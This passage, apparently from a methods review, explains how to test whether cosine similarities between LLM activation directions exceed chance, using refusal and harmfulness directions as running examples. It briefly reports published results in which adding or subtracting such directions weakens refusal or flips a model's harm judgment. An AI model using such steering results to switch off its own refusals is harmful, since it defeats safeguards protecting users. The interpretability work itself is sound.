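To argue that their cosines aren't noise, Zhong and Li compare them with those of a single random direction, which is a poor guide to how much random cosines vary. In Llama, the random direction's cosine with the assistant direction was −0.042, which is unusually large at 2.7 standard deviations from zero. Zhong and Li call the random cosines an order of magnitude smaller than the others, but this isn't true of the weakest pair. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 coordinates, the refusal and assistant directions had a cosine of −0.060, less than twice the size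 of the −0.032 between the refusal direction and the random one. The formula gives a better test, and it puts −0.060 at 3.6 standard deviations from zero. The refusal direction's component along the assistant direction accounts for 0.4% of its squared length.

A small cosine can still matter if a researcher adds a long vector. The compliant-persona and refusal directions in Llama have a cosine of −0.180, and Zhong and Li infer that steering towards the persona doesn't suppress refusal simply by cancelling the refusal direction. However, the vector they add is three times as long as a reference vector, so it lowers the projection on the refusal direction by 3 × 0.18 = 0.54 reference lengths. Whether this is negligible depends on the gap between the projections of harmful and harmless prompts, which the cosine doesn't measure.

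### Correcting for a search over layers and tokens

Researchers usually test more than one layer or token. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) tests the difference in means from every layer, and *COSMIC* (2025) chooses a refusal direction from candidates at different tokens and layers. Suppose a researcher compares a new direction with the refusal direction at all 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens of Llama 3 8B, and reports the largest of the 160 cosines. If the cosines were independent and random, the largest would typically be about 0.045 in absolute value, and the chance that at least one fell outside the 99% range for a single cosine, ±0.040, would be 80%.

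The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For an overall error rate of 1%, each of the 160 cosines is tested at 0.01 / 160 = 0.0000625. In a two-sided test, this corresponds to 4.0 standard deviations, so the threshold rises from 0.040 to 4.0 / 64 = 0.0625. The correction works because the chance of at least one false positive is never greater than the sum of the chances for each comparison.

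The threshold rises so little because the tails of the distribution fall off very fast. Cai and colleagues derive the distribution of the smallest angle among many random directions. Even among the almost 500,000 pairs formed by 1,000 random directions with 4,096 coordinates, the closest pair typically has a cosine of only about 0.07. Searching many directions can therefore explain a cosine of 0.05 but not one of 0.3.

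The correction is needed only if the cosine influenced which result the researcher reports. Arditi and colleagues choose their refusal direction by its effect on the model's replies. Comparing that direction with one other direction, chosen without looking at the cosine, is a single test and needs no correction.

An average of many cosines varies less than a single cosine, so it needs a narrower chance range. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the embeddings of human-written passages from those of AI-written counterparts. It then compares the average cosine between these differences with ±0.108, which is three standard deviations for a single random pair in 768 dimensions. For 100 random directions, the average over all pairs has a standard deviation of only 0.0005, so the paper's range is much wider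 than chance requires.

### Correlated layers and the simulated maximum

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, directions from neighbouring layers tend to be similar. The 160 cosines therefore amount to fewer than 160 independent comparisons, and the Bonferroni threshold is higher than necessary. In the extreme case where a token gives the same pair of directions at every layer, there are only five distinct comparisons and the threshold is 0.048.

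*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares steering directions with their versions at other layers in four models. The absolute cosine was about 0.5 two layers apart and close to the random level eight layers apart. For one direction, which represents a risk-taking persona, the cosine was still about 0.4 to 0.5 even 14 to 16 layers apart.

Simulating the largest cosine accounts for these correlations. Suppose first that the researcher compares one fixed direction with 160 versions of another. The simulation replaces the fixed direction with a random one, computes its cosines with all 160 real versions, and records the largest absolute value. Repeating this with new random directions gives the distribution of the maximum under chance. Similar versions give similar cosines because each random direction is compared with all of them. Across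 random directions, the correlation between the cosines for two versions equals the cosine between those versions.

If both directions change with the layer and token, the simulation can apply one random rotation to all 160 versions of one direction, then compare each with the other direction's version at the same layer and token. The rotation preserves the angles among the rotated versions but removes any relation to the other direction. The correlation between two of the resulting cosines is then the cosine between the two versions of the first direction multiplied by the cosine between the two versions of the second. If both of those are 0.5, the correlation is 0.25, so the simulated threshold may be only slightly below 0.0625. Drawing 160 separate random vectors would be a mistake, because it removes the correlation and gives roughly the Bonferroni threshold.

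### P-values from a limited number of draws

Suppose that r of B random draws give a value at least as large as the observed one. The obvious p-value is r/B, but it is too small on average and can even be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the right formula is

p = (r + 1) / (B + 1)

If the observed value is another random draw from the same distribution as the B simulated values, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the B + 1 values. The chance that at most r simulated values exceed it is therefore (r + 1) / (B + 1). *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that this p-value is valid for any number of draws, though it can't be very small with few draws.

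With B = 100 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. This is just below the 1% threshold for a single test, but far above the 0.0000625 that the Bonferroni correction requires for 160 comparisons. Reaching that level takes at least 15,999 draws, and more if any of them produces a cosine as large as the observed one.

Using r/B hides the problem because it can give a p-value of exactly zero, which is still zero after multiplying by 160. Among 160 unrelated comparisons with 100 draws each, we would expect 160/101, or about 1.6, such p-values. Phipson and Smyth describe the same error in genetics, where testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each gives about 30 p-values of zero even if no gene has an effect.

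The simulated maximum needs far fewer draws because it already accounts for the search. Its p-value only has to be 0.01 or less, so 999 draws are enough, and up to nine of them may equal or exceed the observed maximum. A single cosine under the isotropic baseline needs no simulation because its density has a formula. Some researchers instead run 100 draws and report how many standard deviations the observed value lies from the mean of the draws. Turning that number into a tiny p-value assumes a normal distribution, which is safe for isotropic directions but not for baselines built from real activations.

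A very small p-value may also reflect the number of draws more than the strength of the result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that a p-value of 0.0001 from 10,000 permutations is the lowest the test can resolve rather than an estimate.

### Why passing this baseline is weak evidence

The isotropic baseline assumes that an unrelated direction is equally likely to point anywhere. Directions from a real model don't behave this way, partly because activations vary much more along some axes than others. Huang and colleagues call the baseline an idealized reference for this reason and add a second check that randomly flips the signs of their differences.

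Large individual coordinates can also raise a cosine. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* finds that the coordinates of refusal directions roughly follow a normal distribution, except for one to eight outliers, depending on the model. If two directions each have 10% of their squared length in the same coordinate, with the same sign, that coordinate adds 0.1 to their cosine, even if they have nothing else in common. At d = 4,096, this is 6.4 standard deviations.

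The arithmetic used to compute the directions can have the same effect. Kopteva shows that three vectors of equal length that add up to zero always have pairwise cosines of −0.5. This happens when a researcher takes the means of three groups and subtracts their overall average from each. In 384 dimensions, −0.5 is almost ten standard deviations from zero, but here it comes only from the subtraction. With 11 groups, the average cosine would be −0.1.

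A cosine above the random baseline also does not show that a direction affects behaviour. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, steering vectors from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 in Qwen-3.5 9B, at least 15 standard deviations from zero, but steering had no measurable effect on the behaviour under study.

Nadaf measured how much the chance level can rise in a model with 5,120 coordinates. He compared how three separate fine-tunings on harmful advice had shifted the model's activations, after removing a component common to all three. The shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.90, far above both the isotropic level of 0.014 and the 0.11 that the same procedure gave for random changes to the weights. The level for random changes is higher than the isotropic level because removing a shared component leaves related remainders even when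 the original shifts have nothing in common. A similarity of 0.10 would have been seven times the isotropic level but no higher than the level for random changes.

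## Baselines built from the model's own activations

Two directions from the same model can have a large cosine similarity even if they come from unrelated contrasts, because both can point largely along the axes on which activations vary most. Researchers estimate how large this similarity can be by generating control directions from the activations themselves.

### Why activations favour some directions

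Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, documented an early form of the problem in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four older language models with 768 coordinates per activation. They computed cosines between the activations of randomly chosen tokens and split each cosine into the contributions of individual coordinates. In the later layers, one to five coordinates dominated the result. The effect was most extreme in XLNet, where a single coordinate contributed about 99% of the average cosine in two layers. In XLNet's final layer, the leading coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

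The dominant coordinates also determined which tokens looked similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel dropped one coordinate from XLNet's final layer, the cosines computed from the remaining 767 explained only about 3% of the variation in the original cosines. But setting the dominant coordinates to zero did not change the models' predictions as much as it changed the cosines. To keep these coordinates from dominating, the two researchers standardized the activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

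These results concern raw activations, and only part of the problem carries over to a difference in means. A coordinate that is always close to 180 cancels in the subtraction, but one that varies a lot between prompts adds noise to every direction a researcher estimates.

For current models, the evidence concerns axes rather than single coordinates. The principal components of a set of activations are the axes along which they vary most, and each is a weighted mixture of coordinates. *SteerCheck* drew random directions within the top eight principal components of Qwen3-14B at layer 28 and measured their cosines with a steering vector. The standard deviation was 0.338. A random direction within eight dimensions has a cosine with a standard deviation of 1/√8 with any fixed direction inside them. If a share s of the steering vector's squared length lies within the eight components, the standard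 deviation is therefore √(s/8), which gives

s = 8 × 0.3376² ≈ 0.91

Eight axes contain about 91% of the steering vector's squared length. Eight random axes out of 5,120 would contain 0.16% on average. Some of this overlap may come from how the axes were constructed, because principal components computed from the same contrasting examples would partly pick up the contrast itself.

### The effective dimension

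The covariance matrix Σ records how the coordinates vary, separately and together, across prompts at one layer and token. Its trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the coordinates' variances, which the section on new prompts called the total variance V. Suppose we draw a random vector g whose coordinates have covariance Σ, and compare it with a fixed direction u of length one. The dot product g · u has variance uᵀΣu, which is the variance of the activations along u. The average squared length of g is tr Σ. Dividing one by the other gives the approximate variance of the cosine, so

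standard deviation of the cosine ≈ √(uᵀΣu / tr Σ)

For random directions drawn with the same covariance as the activations, the typical size of the cosine with u is the square root of the share of the total variance that lies along u. For example, if 4% of the variance lies along the refusal direction, the typical cosine is 0.2. Under the isotropic baseline, it would be 0.016 in a model with 4,096 coordinates.

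If u is also a random direction with the same spread, we need the average of this share over all such directions. The average of uᵀΣu before scaling is tr(Σ²), and dividing by the average squared length gives tr(Σ²) / tr Σ. The average share is therefore tr(Σ²) / (tr Σ)². Its reciprocal is the effective dimension:

D = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

standard deviation of the cosine ≈ 1/√D

If the variances along the principal components are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, D is the square of their sum, divided by the sum of their squares. When all d variances are equal, D equals d and the formula reduces to the isotropic one. When all the variance lies along a single axis, D is 1.

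At an effective dimension of 100, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the variance is spread equally over 100 axes, about a third of random pairs have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1. Pairs of isotropic directions with 4,096 coordinates almost never have a cosine that far from zero.

It doesn't take an extreme model to get an effective dimension that low. Suppose one axis has 10% of the total variance and the other 4,095 axes share the rest equally. Then

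D = 1 / (0.1² + 0.9² / 4,095) ≈ 98

The formula is approximate because it divides one average by another. In this example, allowing for the varying length of the vectors gives a standard deviation of 0.087 instead of 0.101. The distribution also has heavier tails than a normal one, because two vectors need only share a large component along the same axis to have a large cosine. P-values should therefore come from counting the draws at least as extreme as the observed cosine.

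The effective dimension D describes the noise in a difference in means particularly well. If we randomly split prompts of the same kind into two sets of n, the difference between their average activations has covariance 2Σ/n. The factor 2/n changes the typical length of the difference but not the distribution of its direction. Two such differences from separate prompts therefore have a typical cosine of 1/√D, even though both are noise.

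Estimating D requires enough prompts, because a covariance matrix computed from n prompts has at most n − 1 axes with any variance, so the estimate can't exceed n − 1. With 64 prompts, the estimate would be at most 63 even if the true value were 1,000.

### How to build each baseline

Four kinds of control direction are useful for different questions.

| Baseline | Construction | What it preserves | What it removes |
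|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance-matched | Draw random vectors with the covariance of the activations | The variance along every axis | The labels and the contrast between prompt sets |
| Principal components | Draw random vectors within the top k components | The subspace where activations vary most | Differences in variance within the subspace, and everything outside it |
| Label-scrambled | Randomize the labels and rerun the procedure | The prompts, sample size and arithmetic | Every consistent difference between the labelled sets |
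| Unrelated contrasts | Run the procedure on prompt sets that differ in something else | A real difference between two sets of prompts | The concept, if the contrasts are truly unrelated to it |

A researcher can draw a covariance-matched direction by subtracting the mean from each activation, multiplying each result by its own random number from a standard normal distribution, adding the products and scaling the sum to length one. This avoids computing the covariance matrix, which has almost 17 million entries for 4,096 coordinates. The activations should come from the same layer and token as the direction under test.

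If the covariance comes from harmful and harmless prompts together, it includes the difference between the two sets, so the control directions tend to have a component along the refusal direction. Subtracting each set's own mean instead of the overall mean removes that difference, so the controls represent only the variation among prompts of the same kind.

If the baseline uses random directions from the span of the top k principal components, the spread of their cosines with the target depends heavily on k. With eight components, the standard deviation of the cosine is √(s/8), where s is the fraction of the target's squared length that lies in the span. With 100 components, the standard deviation can't be more than 0.1, even if the span contains the whole target. A researcher who chose k after looking at the cosines could make the same result look ordinary or remarkable. This baseline also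 gives every component equal weight, although the first may have many times the variance of the eighth.

To build a label-scrambled direction from unpaired prompts, the researcher pools the prompts, randomly reassigns them to two sets of the original sizes, and recomputes the difference in means. If the prompts come in matched pairs, the researcher instead flips the sign of each pair's difference at random and averages the results. The researcher should repeat any other step in the procedure, such as choosing the best layer, for each scrambled version.

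Scrambling is harder when a concept has more than two values. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied multiple-choice questions in which a misleading hint names one of up to seven answer options. The target directions represent the change from one named option to another. To create controls, Eftekharizadeh shuffled the option labels separately for each question and refitted the directions to the same activations. Shuffling changes which options are compared with each other, which could have left the controls with less information. In 200 shuffles for each of the five groups of questions used in fitting, the scrambled comparisons always linked all the options into one network, while the real comparisons formed one to three separate networks. The scrambled networks were also denser, but the controls were at no disadvantage in how fully the options were linked.

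Directions from unrelated contrasts most closely match how researchers compare concepts in practice. Someone testing the cosine between two refusal-related directions could compute baseline directions by contrasting cooking questions with sport questions, or formal requests with informal ones. The baseline directions should be computed with the same chat template, token position, layer and number of prompts as the refusal-related ones, and have similar split-half cosines.

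Finding enough contrasts is difficult, since a p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99 of them. Deciding whether a contrast is unrelated also takes judgement. For example, a contrast between formal and informal requests could involve refusal if the model is more likely to refuse one style.

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) tested whether differences between experimental conditions pointed the same way across a task. As a control, they shuffled the order of the coordinates independently within each condition. This keeps the same values but moves a dominant coordinate to a different position in each condition.

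Shuffling is a weak control for the cosine between two directions that have already been computed. If we shuffle the coordinates of one direction, the standard deviation of the cosine is at most 1/√(d − 1), nearly the same as for random isotropic directions. A coordinate that dominates both directions would therefore still make their cosine look exceptional.

### Measured cosines for three baselines

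*SteerCheck* gives an unusually complete comparison. It tests a steering vector against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. The vector is the average difference in Qwen3-14B's layer 28 activations between the two examples in each of 128 pairs. The table shows the cosines between this vector and 320 control directions of each kind.

| Control directions | Standard deviation | 5th to 95th percentile | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
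|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | −0.022 to 0.024 | 0% |
| Top eight principal components | 0.338 | −0.554 to 0.574 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized pairs | 0.577 | −0.873 to 0.875 | 25.3% |

A cosine of 0.3 with this steering vector would be 21 standard deviations from zero on the isotropic baseline, but less than one on either of the others. A direction could reach 0.3 just by lying in the subspace where the activations vary most, whether or not it has any specific connection to sycophancy.

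The sign-randomized directions have the widest spread of cosines with the steering vector, even though randomizing the signs is supposed to remove the label. Their average cosine is close to zero because as many point against the steering vector as with it, but a typical one is far from perpendicular.

### Why scrambled directions stay close to the original

*SteerCheck* traces the wide spread to the differences within pairs. Let d₁, …, dₙ be these differences, let u be the direction of their average, and let pᵢ = dᵢ · u be the projection of each difference on u. Scrambling multiplies each difference by a random sign εᵢ, either +1 or −1, before averaging:

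v = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ

(Here Σ denotes a sum over the pairs, not the covariance matrix.) The component of v along u is (1/n) Σ εᵢpᵢ. It averages zero over the random signs, and because the signs are independent, its variance is Σpᵢ² / n². For the same reason, the average squared length of v is Σ|dᵢ|² / n². Dividing the first by the second and taking the square root gives the approximate standard deviation of the cosine between v and u:

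A = √(Σpᵢ² / Σ|dᵢ|²)

A squared is the share of the differences' total squared length that lies along their average direction. For the vector against sycophancy, A is 0.606, so the share is 37%. The predicted standard deviation, also 0.606, is close to the measured 0.577.

The number of pairs cancels out of the formula. Using more pairs makes the scrambled vector shorter, but doesn't turn it away from the original direction.

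The invented activations in the first section show the effect on a small scale. Pairing each harmful prompt with its harmless counterpart gives the differences (3, 4), (3, 2) and (3, 6), whose average is (3, 4). If we flip the sign of the first difference alone, the sum is (3, 4), which is the original direction. Flipping the second alone gives (3, 8), with a cosine of 0.96 to the original, and flipping the third alone gives (3, 0), with a cosine of 0.6. The remaining sign patterns give the original direction, its reverse, or the reverse of one of these three, so every cosine is at least 0.6 in absolute value. Real activations have many more dimensions in which the pairs can differ, so their scrambled directions spread out more.

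The pattern also appears outside layer 28. *SteerCheck* simulates 4,000 scrambled directions for each of 21 combinations of layer, behaviour and model, and finds standard deviations between 0.440 and 0.921. A differs from the simulated value by 0.075 on average, and is less accurate when some pairs have much longer differences than others. All 21 combinations come from two related Qwen models, so other model families may have lower values.

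Scrambling unpaired prompts has a similar effect, which we can calculate from the quantities in the section on new prompts. Suppose two equally large sets each have total variance V, and S is the squared distance between their means. Pooling them adds S/4 to the total variance, all of it along the true difference between the means. That direction therefore holds at least (S/4) / (V + S/4) of the pooled variance. Varshney's refusal measurements had S = 0.70V at layer 12, which gives a share of 15% and a standard deviation of about 0.39 for the cosine similarity between the scrambled and true differences. At layer 16, where S = 2.45V, the standard deviation is about 0.62. These figures run somewhat high when most of the variance lies along one axis, but scrambled versions of a contrast still resemble it more when the contrast is strong.

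### Why this does not invalidate the randomization test

A randomization test requires the labels to be exchangeable, meaning that if the hypothesis under test were true, either member of a pair was equally likely to get the positive label. The original vector would then be one of 2ⁿ equally likely results, one for each pattern of signs. The p-value formula from the previous section is therefore valid even if the controls are related to the target and point in similar directions.

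A scrambled direction whose cosine with the original is 0.9 contains most of the original, so it will probably have much of the same effect. In *SteerCheck*, four scrambled directions changed the model's behaviour more than the original did, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it. If the original fails to outperform such directions, that is weak evidence that it has nothing to do with its label.

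Passing the test doesn't show that the label names the right concept either. In the pairs against sycophancy, the positive answer always begins with "No" and the negative one with "Yes". Random sign flips remove this difference along with any difference in sycophancy, so a steering vector that represents only the opening word could outperform its scrambled versions.

Researchers can reduce the alignment by flipping exactly half the signs. *SteerCheck* does this in a later set of experiments, with eight positive and eight negative signs in each block of 16 pairs. The part of the difference that all pairs share then cancels, and A no longer predicts the alignment. The scrambled direction can still resemble the original if the pairs vary along it. However, the original pattern, in which every sign is positive, is never one of the balanced draws, so the argument that the original is equally likely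 to hold any rank no longer applies exactly.

Alignment between the scrambled versions and the original direction causes a more basic problem when the score is a cosine. Suppose the original direction has a cosine of c with another direction b, and the scrambled versions' components along the original have a standard deviation of A. These components alone give the scrambled versions' cosines with b a standard deviation of c × A, and variation along other axes usually adds to it. The observed cosine, c, is then at most 1/A standard deviations from zero. For A = 0.606, this limit is 1.65, even if b is identical to the original direction.

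Taking the dot product before scaling the vectors to length one largely avoids the problem, because scrambling shortens the average difference and scaling removes that difference in length. With 128 pairs that all project equally on b, the original dot product is √128, or about 11, standard deviations from zero. The researcher can use the dot product to test whether the two directions are related, and the cosine to describe how closely.

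### Two directions that subtract the same prompts

The arithmetic can also produce a high cosine without any help from the shape of the activations. Suppose a, b and c are the mean activations of three sets of prompts, measured from a common centre. Suppose also that they are independent of one another and equally far from the centre, each with an expected squared distance of W. The dot product of a − c and b − c is

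(a − c) · (b − c) = a · b − a · c − c · b + c · c

The first three terms average zero because the means are independent, and the last averages W. The squared length of each difference averages W + W = 2W. The expected cosine is therefore approximately W / (2W) = 0.5.

Two differences between means can have a cosine of about 0.5 or −0.5 even when the three sets of activations involved are unrelated. In many dimensions, three independent means a, b and c at equal distances from the centre form a nearly equilateral triangle. Its angles are about 60°, so a − c and b − c have a cosine of about 0.5. Reversing one subtraction reverses the sign, so a − c and c − b have a cosine of about −0.5.

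A refusal direction adds the mean activation on harmful prompts, and an adversarial-prompt direction subtracts it. A negative cosine between the two may come partly from this shared mean, even if the adversarial text has no effect on refusal.

The expected cosine is 0.5 only if the sets are equally far from the centre. If the shared set's squared distance from the centre is γ and each other set's is α, the expected cosine is γ / (α + γ). It rises to 0.8 if the shared set is twice as far from the centre as the others (γ = 4α), and falls to 0.2 if it is half as far (γ = α/4).

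Ten of the 11 refusal directions that Joad and colleagues compared share a benign pool. Even for categories with nothing in common, the calculation gives a cosine in the middle of the directions' typical range of 0.4 to 0.6. The shared pool could raise the cosines in two ways, one with a much larger effect than the other.

Shared sampling noise is the smaller source of extra cosine similarity. If two directions are computed by subtracting the mean activation over the same 32 benign prompts, both contain the same error in that mean. When the refused and benign sets have equal variance, this error accounts for half the sampling noise and adds (1 − r)/2 to the cosine, where r is the reliability of each direction. If r is 0.956, the lowest within-category cosine that Joad and colleagues report, the increase is 0.02. With a more pessimistic r of 0.90, it is still only 0.05.

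The larger effect comes from the true means, and adding prompts doesn't reduce it. The benign pool may differ from every refused category in source, style or subject matter, as well as in whether the model should comply. Every direction computed by subtracting the pool's mean includes all of these differences. An average cosine of 0.5 among many directions means that about half of each direction's squared length is shared by them all. The cosines don't show how much of this shared part represents refusal and how much represents some other peculiarity of the benign prompts.

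Two directions that share a set can still have a cosine far from 0.5. The harmful-refusal and benign-refusal directions of Joad and colleagues both subtract harmless requests that the model answered, but their cosine is 0.10. The assumption of independence fails here because two of the three sets consist of harmless requests. Whatever distinguishes harmless requests from harmful ones largely cancels in the benign-refusal direction but remains in the harmful-refusal direction.

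The shared pool alone also can't explain the range of cosines between the categories. If all categories were equally far from the centre, the benign mean would have to be 3.4 times as far from it as they are to produce the cosine of 0.92 between crimes and hate speech, but only 0.4 times as far to produce the cosine of 0.13 between incomplete requests and general safety. The benign mean can't be at both distances, so the categories must differ in how they relate to one another or in how far they lie from the centre.

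Given this calculation, a typical cosine of 0.5 is poor evidence that the categories share a refusal component. It is still compatible with the categories having distinct directions, because removing the shared pool's contribution would generally make those directions less similar.

Taking a fresh sample of benign prompts for each category would remove the shared noise but not the larger effect. To measure that effect, researchers could take several kinds of ordinary request that the model answers, such as recipes, travel questions and requests for poems, and subtract the same benign pool from each. If the resulting directions also had cosines of about 0.5 with one another, refusal would not be needed to explain the typical similarity between refusal categories. If their cosines were close to zero, the shared pool could explain little of that similarity.

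## Which token the activation is read from

A difference in means also depends on which token position the researcher reads the activations from. Two positions with access to the complete request can still give nearly perpendicular directions. Some researchers take this as evidence that the model holds different information at the two positions, but the choice of prompts or method can also make the directions differ this much.

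### Why positions differ after the same request

In Llama 3, the last token of the user's request is at position −6, just before the five post-instruction tokens. All six tokens can draw on the complete request, but each starts from a different vector. The starting vector at position −6 depends on the word or punctuation mark that ends the request, while the one at each later position is the same for every prompt. A token's activation also helps determine how heavily attention weights each earlier token, so two tokens can take different information from the same text.

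The model also predicts different things at these positions. At position −6, it hasn't yet processed the marker that closes the user's turn, so "Explain how to make a bomb" could still continue with "disposal robot". At position −1, it predicts the first token of the reply, so the activation there has to contain the information that determines whether the reply starts with "Sure" or "I cannot".

At position −1, the model can use an assessment of the request that it formed at position −6, but not the other way round. It could therefore judge the request at one position and decide how to reply at a later one, though experiments are needed to show whether it does.

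### How to compare positions

Researchers should report the token as well as its index, because the same index can refer to different tokens in different templates. Joad and colleagues read Gemma 2 at position −2, which is the word "model". In Llama 3, position −2 is the marker that ends the assistant header. If a template has fewer than five post-instruction tokens, position −5 falls inside the request. If the software pads on the right, position −1 is a padding token. Printing the last ten tokens of a few formatted prompts is enough to catch these mistakes.

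The comparison should cover the last few tokens of the request and every post-instruction token. At each position, the researcher computes a difference in means from the same prompts at the same layer, using the random halves from the split-half procedure. Let c_ij be the average cosine between the direction at position i from one half and the direction at position j from the other. The directions come from separate halves because a prompt that is unusual at one position is probably unusual at the next, so directions from the same prompts share some of their errors. In the matrix of these values, the diagonal entries c_ii are the ordinary split-half cosines, and the other entries show how similar the directions at different positions are. Dividing c_ij by √(c_ii × c_jj) corrects it for sampling noise.

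The cosine matrix doesn't show whether a direction from one position is useful at another. To test this, the researcher projects new prompts' activations at position j onto the direction from position i and computes the AUROC. If the mean difference at position j has length L, and c is the cosine between the two directions, the gap between the two sets of projections is L × c. The AUROC depends on how large this gap is relative to σ, the standard deviation of the projections among prompts of the same kind. If L is 20σ and c is 0.1, the gap is 2σ, which gives an AUROC of 0.92 for normally distributed projections. A direction can therefore separate harmful from harmless prompts at a position whose own direction is almost perpendicular to it.

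### Two positions in three chat models

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the request with the last post-instruction token in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They first removed the post-instruction tokens and measured how often the models refused harmful requests from AdvBench.

| Model | Refusals with post-instruction tokens | Refusals without them |
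|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

They suggest that the models may not form a refusal signal until they process the post-instruction tokens. Refusals drop sharply when these tokens are removed, and the sample replies show real compliance, such as Llama 2 beginning a tutorial on manipulating people. But all three models still refused most of the requests without these tokens, so refusal can't depend on them entirely. Removing the tokens also gives the model an unusual input with no sign that the user has finished, which may explain some of the drop.

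The team then examined what makes two prompts' activations similar at each token position. They averaged the activations on harmful requests that the model refused, and separately on harmless requests that it accepted. They scored every other prompt by its cosine with the refused-harmful average minus its cosine with the accepted-harmless average. The most informative prompts are harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused, because their scores should differ depending on whether similarity tracks harmfulness or refusal.

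At the last token of the request, the scores followed harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to the refused-harmful average, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the accepted-harmless average. At the last post-instruction token, each group was closer to the other average, so the scores followed refusal. This reversal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. The team also tested the two tokens before the end of the request and all the tokens between the two main positions. Averaged over layers 9 to 20, only the scores at the last token of the request grouped both kinds of misjudged prompt by harmfulness in all three models.

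A constant offset between the positions can't explain the switch, because it would move both groups the same way. The choice of prompts is a more serious problem, because the refused harmless requests come from XSTest and the average for accepted harmless requests also includes XSTest prompts. The two groups therefore share a style, and probably often a final question mark, which could make their activations similar at the last token of the request even if the model didn't represent harm.

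The appendix on data indicates that the team selected the accepted harmful requests separately for each position. For the last token of the request, they could use requests that the model accepted only when the post-instruction tokens were missing. For the last post-instruction token, they needed requests that the model accepted with the full template, and they had to take most of these from another benchmark, SORRY-Bench. If so, part of the switch in this group may come from changing the prompts rather than the position. Scoring the same prompts at both positions would show whether it does.

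### What a cosine of 0.1 means here

Zhao and colleagues next computed a difference in means at each position. They call the direction from the last token of the request the "harmfulness direction" and the one from the last post-instruction token the "refusal direction". Both mainly contrast harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it accepts, so the evidence for giving them different names has to come from how the directions behave, not from the prompts alone.

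On Llama 2, the average cosine between the two directions was about 0.1. Two estimates of the same direction would have a cosine close to 1, given enough prompts. To show that 0.1 is low, the team instead compared it with the cosines between single activations and the refusal direction, which averaged 0.57 for refused requests and −0.14 for accepted ones. But a single activation also contains the request's topic, its wording and whatever is common to all prompts, which lowers its cosine with the refusal direction. So the fact that 0.1 is a third of the way from the accepted to the refused average doesn't show how similar the two directions are.

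The two split-half cosines give a better upper reference. If both are about 0.95, a cosine of 0.1 is far too low for the two directions to be noisy versions of the same one. The lower reference is less clear. A cosine of 0.1 is far above isotropic chance in a model as wide as Llama 2, but two unrelated contrasts can easily reach it if the activations have a low effective dimension. The result supports the claim that the directions are mostly different, but it doesn't show whether their small overlap has anything to do with harm.

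Newer models give similar values, but not at every layer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between a harm direction read from the request and a refusal direction read from a later token in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. In *HARC* (2026), Chua, Wu and colleagues used the same prompts for both directions and changed only the token they read the activations from. They used 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, it peaked around layer 12, where they describe the two directions as tightly coupled, and fell in the late layers. An average over all layers can hide a range of layers where the two positions give similar directions.

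### The reply-inversion test

Ordinary steering doesn't separate the harmfulness and refusal directions well. When Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to Llama 3's activations on harmless requests, the model refused up to 94% of them, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. To tell the directions apart, the researchers needed a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it would lead to different answers.

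They therefore added a question after each request: "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." A model that judges the request harmful should answer "Certainly", which resembles agreement, whereas a push towards refusal should make "No" more likely.

On harmless requests, Qwen2 normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answers from "Certainly" to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. Results were similar on Llama 3 and with other wordings of the question.

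Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", so the direction does affect the answer, but in the opposite way to the harmfulness direction. This result is more informative than an unchanged answer, which could mean that the refusal direction does nothing in this task. It is also much better evidence than the low cosine that the two directions have different roles.

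However, the team added the harmfulness direction only at tokens before the question, and the refusal direction at all input tokens, including the post-instruction ones. They did this because the refusal direction had almost no effect on Qwen2 when they added it only to the request. That suggests position matters, but it also means that the main comparison changes both the direction and the tokens. A complete test would add each direction to the request alone, to the post-instruction tokens alone and to both, at matched strengths.

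The team also computed separate directions for different categories of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. Subtracting the harmfulness direction for the same category made the model answer "No" to every harmful request in the test set, while subtracting the one for political campaigning did so for only 32%. We would expect these results if the model represents kinds of harm at the end of the request and a common refusal decision later. But the end of the request may also hold more information about its topic, which would make directions for different categories less similar even if the model doesn't represent harm in finer detail there.

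### Choosing a position by search

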